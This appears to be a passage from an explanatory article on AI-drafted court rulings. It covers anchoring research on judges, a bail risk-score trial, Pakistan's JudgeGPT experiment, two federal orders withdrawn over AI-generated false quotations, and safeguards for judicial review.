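The company regards consistency as a benefit. Kralik quotes Klapper as hoping that people will get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Virginia and California have different laws, so the correct ruling will often differ. The goal makes more sense within one state, because chance currently plays too large a role. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies in which asylum decisions varied enormously between judges even though courts assigned the cases at random.

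Kralik replies that a lack of independent thinking is a bigger problem for courts than a lack of conformity. Trial judges often face questions that no precedent settles. If several judges answer a question differently, an appeals court can compare their reasons before choosing a rule for everyone.

Suppose 20 judges have to interpret a new statute, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. If they work independently, about two will get it wrong, and lawyers will notice the conflicting rulings and appeal. If all 20 adopt the reading of one program with the same error rate, there is a 10% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of wrong rulings is still two, but no conflict between judges would reveal the mistake. Once somebody found it, the company could correct it for all 20 at once.

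Real courts fall between these cases. Judges already read the same treatises, and they won't accept every draft. Learned Hand also uses models from three companies, but this adds variety only if the models produce separate readings of the law that a judge can compare.

A model may also differ from judges in a consistent direction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. The law usually requires trial judges to follow precedent, so GPT-4o's behavior could be an improvement in many cases, though it's less helpful when the precedents are old or don't fit. The result also comes from a model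 that is now old.

### Would a draft anchor the judge?

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, fears that a judge who reads a draft first will tend to agree with it. KFI AM 640 also quoted an anonymous Los Angeles judge who is not in the pilot, who said that even a draft a judge rejects becomes "your reference point".

Hochman said a tentative recommendation from a human clerk "greatly influences" a judge too. So he accepts McCormack's comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. If clerks' drafts already sway judges, software could bring the same problem to judges who never had a clerk.

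Psychologists have plenty of evidence that judges are prone to anchoring. In the best-known experiment, *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for someone badly hurt in an accident with a delivery truck. The defendant had admitted liability. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss, which claimed that the case was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for federal court. Nearly all of them denied this frivolous motion, yet they awarded 29% less than the other judges.

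The same researchers later found similar effects in other groups. The table shows results from Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*

| Judges | What they met first | Decision without it | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal magistrate judges | A motion mentioning the $75,000 minimum | $1,249,000 average award | $882,000 average award |
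| Administrative law judges | A plaintiff's mention of a $415,300 award on a TV show | $6,250 median award | $50,000 median award |
| New military judges | An unrelated manslaughter case to sentence | 1.15 years on average for a threat with an unloaded gun | 1.61 years on average |

These are large effects from numbers that should have made little or no difference. But the judges were choosing an amount of money or a length of time in short, invented cases. A judge ruling on a summary judgment motion decides yes or no, usually after seeing a long file.

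Whether anchoring also affects such a ruling depends partly on its cause, which psychologists still dispute. One theory is that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. If so, a draft that favored the supermarket could lead the judge to notice the half-hourly sweeps and overlook the missing 3:00 entry.

Another theory is that an anchor distorts only the scale on which people express an answer. In one experiment, estimating a raccoon's weight first lowered people's estimates of a giraffe's weight but didn't affect their estimates of its height. If this theory is right, the anchoring experiments provide little evidence about a ruling that involves no number.

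They are most relevant to motions that do involve one. If a draft suggests that 300 hours was a reasonable time to spend on a case, a judge deciding attorney fees will probably end up closer to 300 than they otherwise would. The same could happen when a judge considers whether a class action settlement is large enough.

Having to write reasons may not protect judges from anchoring. Research on people other than judges suggests that explaining a choice weakens the effect, but Rachlinski and colleagues note that it didn't help when they asked judges to explain their damage awards.

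They also describe a study of real sentences in Maryland. Officials had made mistakes on the forms that produce a recommended sentence, and the wrong recommendations influenced the sentences judges imposed. A wrong recommendation resembles a faulty draft more than a remark about a TV show does, because it came in official paperwork that judges had reason to trust.

### What happened when judges saw a risk score

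The best trial in a working court found a much smaller effect. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which bail hearings included a Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether someone will miss court or commit another crime. The score came with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first randomized trial of such scores in a real court.

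Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10 points. It did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

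The 69.9% figure is a warning for courts that count how often judges accept a draft. A judge may agree with most drafts because most motions have a fairly clear answer. To measure the drafts' influence, the court needs to know what the judge would have decided without them.

The effect might also depend on how researchers set up the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from Dane County's 30-month trial to simulate how such choices can change the measured influence on judges. But other studies of risk scores had similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing and no sign that judges relied too much on the scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time.

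This is good evidence against the idea that judges will do whatever a computer recommends. It isn't very good evidence about drafts, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out of their review. A judge can ignore a risk score without extra work, but a judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another one. If editing takes 30 minutes and starting again takes four hours, a judge with a full calendar has a strong reason to decide that the draft is good enough. This incentive is separate from anchoring, but it also favors keeping the draft.

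A draft also contains many small choices that a score doesn't. An article from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to courts and lawyers, calls them "micro-judgments" and warns that badly designed AI can hide them. In the supermarket case, a draft could say that staff had checked the floor "recently" or that the last logged sweep was 40 minutes before the fall. Both are defensible, but they lead a reader toward different rulings. Martin (2026), in the Thomson Reuters column *The AI Law Professor*, offers the plausible opinion, not backed by a measurement, that an AI draft is "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks like a lawyer's work.

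### An experiment with 1,559 judges

The largest study of judges using generative AI comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani cases and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third, a control group, took the general course without JudgeGPT.

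Courts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of participation, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. That supports McCormack's hope that AI can reduce delay. The special training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. Judges who received it sent an average of 212 prompts, compared with 25 for those who took the general course, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

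Quality was harder to measure. The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the training, and it rated the later one better 59% of the time. The later judgments contained more AI-written text, and language models may rate prose that resembles their own more highly. But two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT-5-mini's assessments 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). Fewer appeals could mean the rulings were better, or only that they looked more convincing to the losing side.

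The main results don't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won. The judges also used it differently from how Los Angeles uses Learned Hand. They mostly asked about legal concepts and got help with writing, and the training steered them toward improving and summarizing text rather than having it write whole documents.

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an experiment in which judges ruled on the same motions with and without a full AI draft. A reasonable guess is that a draft would have little effect on rulings when the law is clear and more in close cases, where a judge could honestly rule either way. The Los Angeles court could test this on its old motions.

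### Two federal rulings that went wrong

Review has already failed in federal courts. Two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI on orders that later turned out to contain errors, PYMNTS reported. Neither case is known to have involved Learned Hand.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order in July 2025 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. The order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements that weren't in the record. State lawyers pointed out the problems, and Wingate replaced it. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a June 2025 opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company, after a lawyer complained that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases.

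Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask what had happened. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules. Both said the court had released a draft before their usual review. Wingate added a second independent review and began requiring printed copies of the cases a draft cites, and Neals put his ban on AI in writing.

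These cases complicate McCormack's comparison, because in both the AI's mistakes reached the judge's chambers through a human assistant. A judge who trusts a clerk may not realize that part of the clerk's draft came from a chatbot. This may be common. In a survey of 112 federal judges that Lebovits describes, 30% said they used AI for legal research, and 39.8% said others in their chambers did.

Learned Hand's links to its sources could have helped someone catch the false quotations, and the judges' normal checks might have caught them. The larger failure was sending out the drafts before those checks, and no software feature can make a judge read a draft. The Los Angeles court could reinforce its review requirement by having its filing system block each ruling until the judge confirms having read it.

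### Ways to keep a draft from taking over

The simplest protection against anchoring is for the judge to decide before seeing an AI draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes does this in areas of law he knows well, using AI to draft a ruling after he has chosen the outcome, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). But this saves less time. If a motion takes four hours to read and research and four to write up, a judge who decides first can save time only on the four hours of writing.

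A simpler version would have the judge read the two main briefs and write down a provisional outcome, with the main reason for it, before opening the draft. The court could then count how often judges changed their minds. Suppose a judge's provisional outcome differed from the draft's on 20 of 100 motions, and the judge switched to the draft's outcome on 15 of them. The draft might have been right each time, but the court would know which rulings to have someone else examine. Research attorneys should do the same, since they usually see the draft before the judge does.

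Another idea is to ask for two drafts, one for each side. The researchers who ran the damages experiment are skeptical of this kind of fix. In a summary for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they wrote that adding a counter-anchor doesn't work well because people tend to focus on one of the anchors. They recommend avoiding misleading anchors where possible. Their advice is about numbers, and a second draft could still be useful because one written for the shopper would be much more likely to mention *Ortega* and the gap in the sweep log. But the judge would have twice as much to read and check, so the court should probably save this for close cases.

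The software could also leave out the recommendation. It would list the disputed facts, the evidence for each side and the relevant cases, and the judge or research attorney would supply the conclusion. This would remove the most obvious anchor and still save a lot of reading. But the software would still make small choices about wording and emphasis, so someone would need to check the sources.

Kralik wants any judge to be free to refuse the software. That would formally protect judges who distrust it, but a judge whose colleagues clear their motions twice as fast may feel pressure to use it too. Schwartz asks for "genuine rather than perfunctory" review and for regular evaluation of accuracy, appeals and workload. The evaluation would also help keep review genuine if it included test drafts with planted errors.

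Limiting AI to pedestrian cases, as Gilbert suggests, would make its mistakes less likely to shape the law. But a judge who relies on the software's summary may not be able to tell which cases are routine. A shopper's fall in a supermarket may seem routine until someone reads the sweep log and finds that the 3:00 entry is missing.
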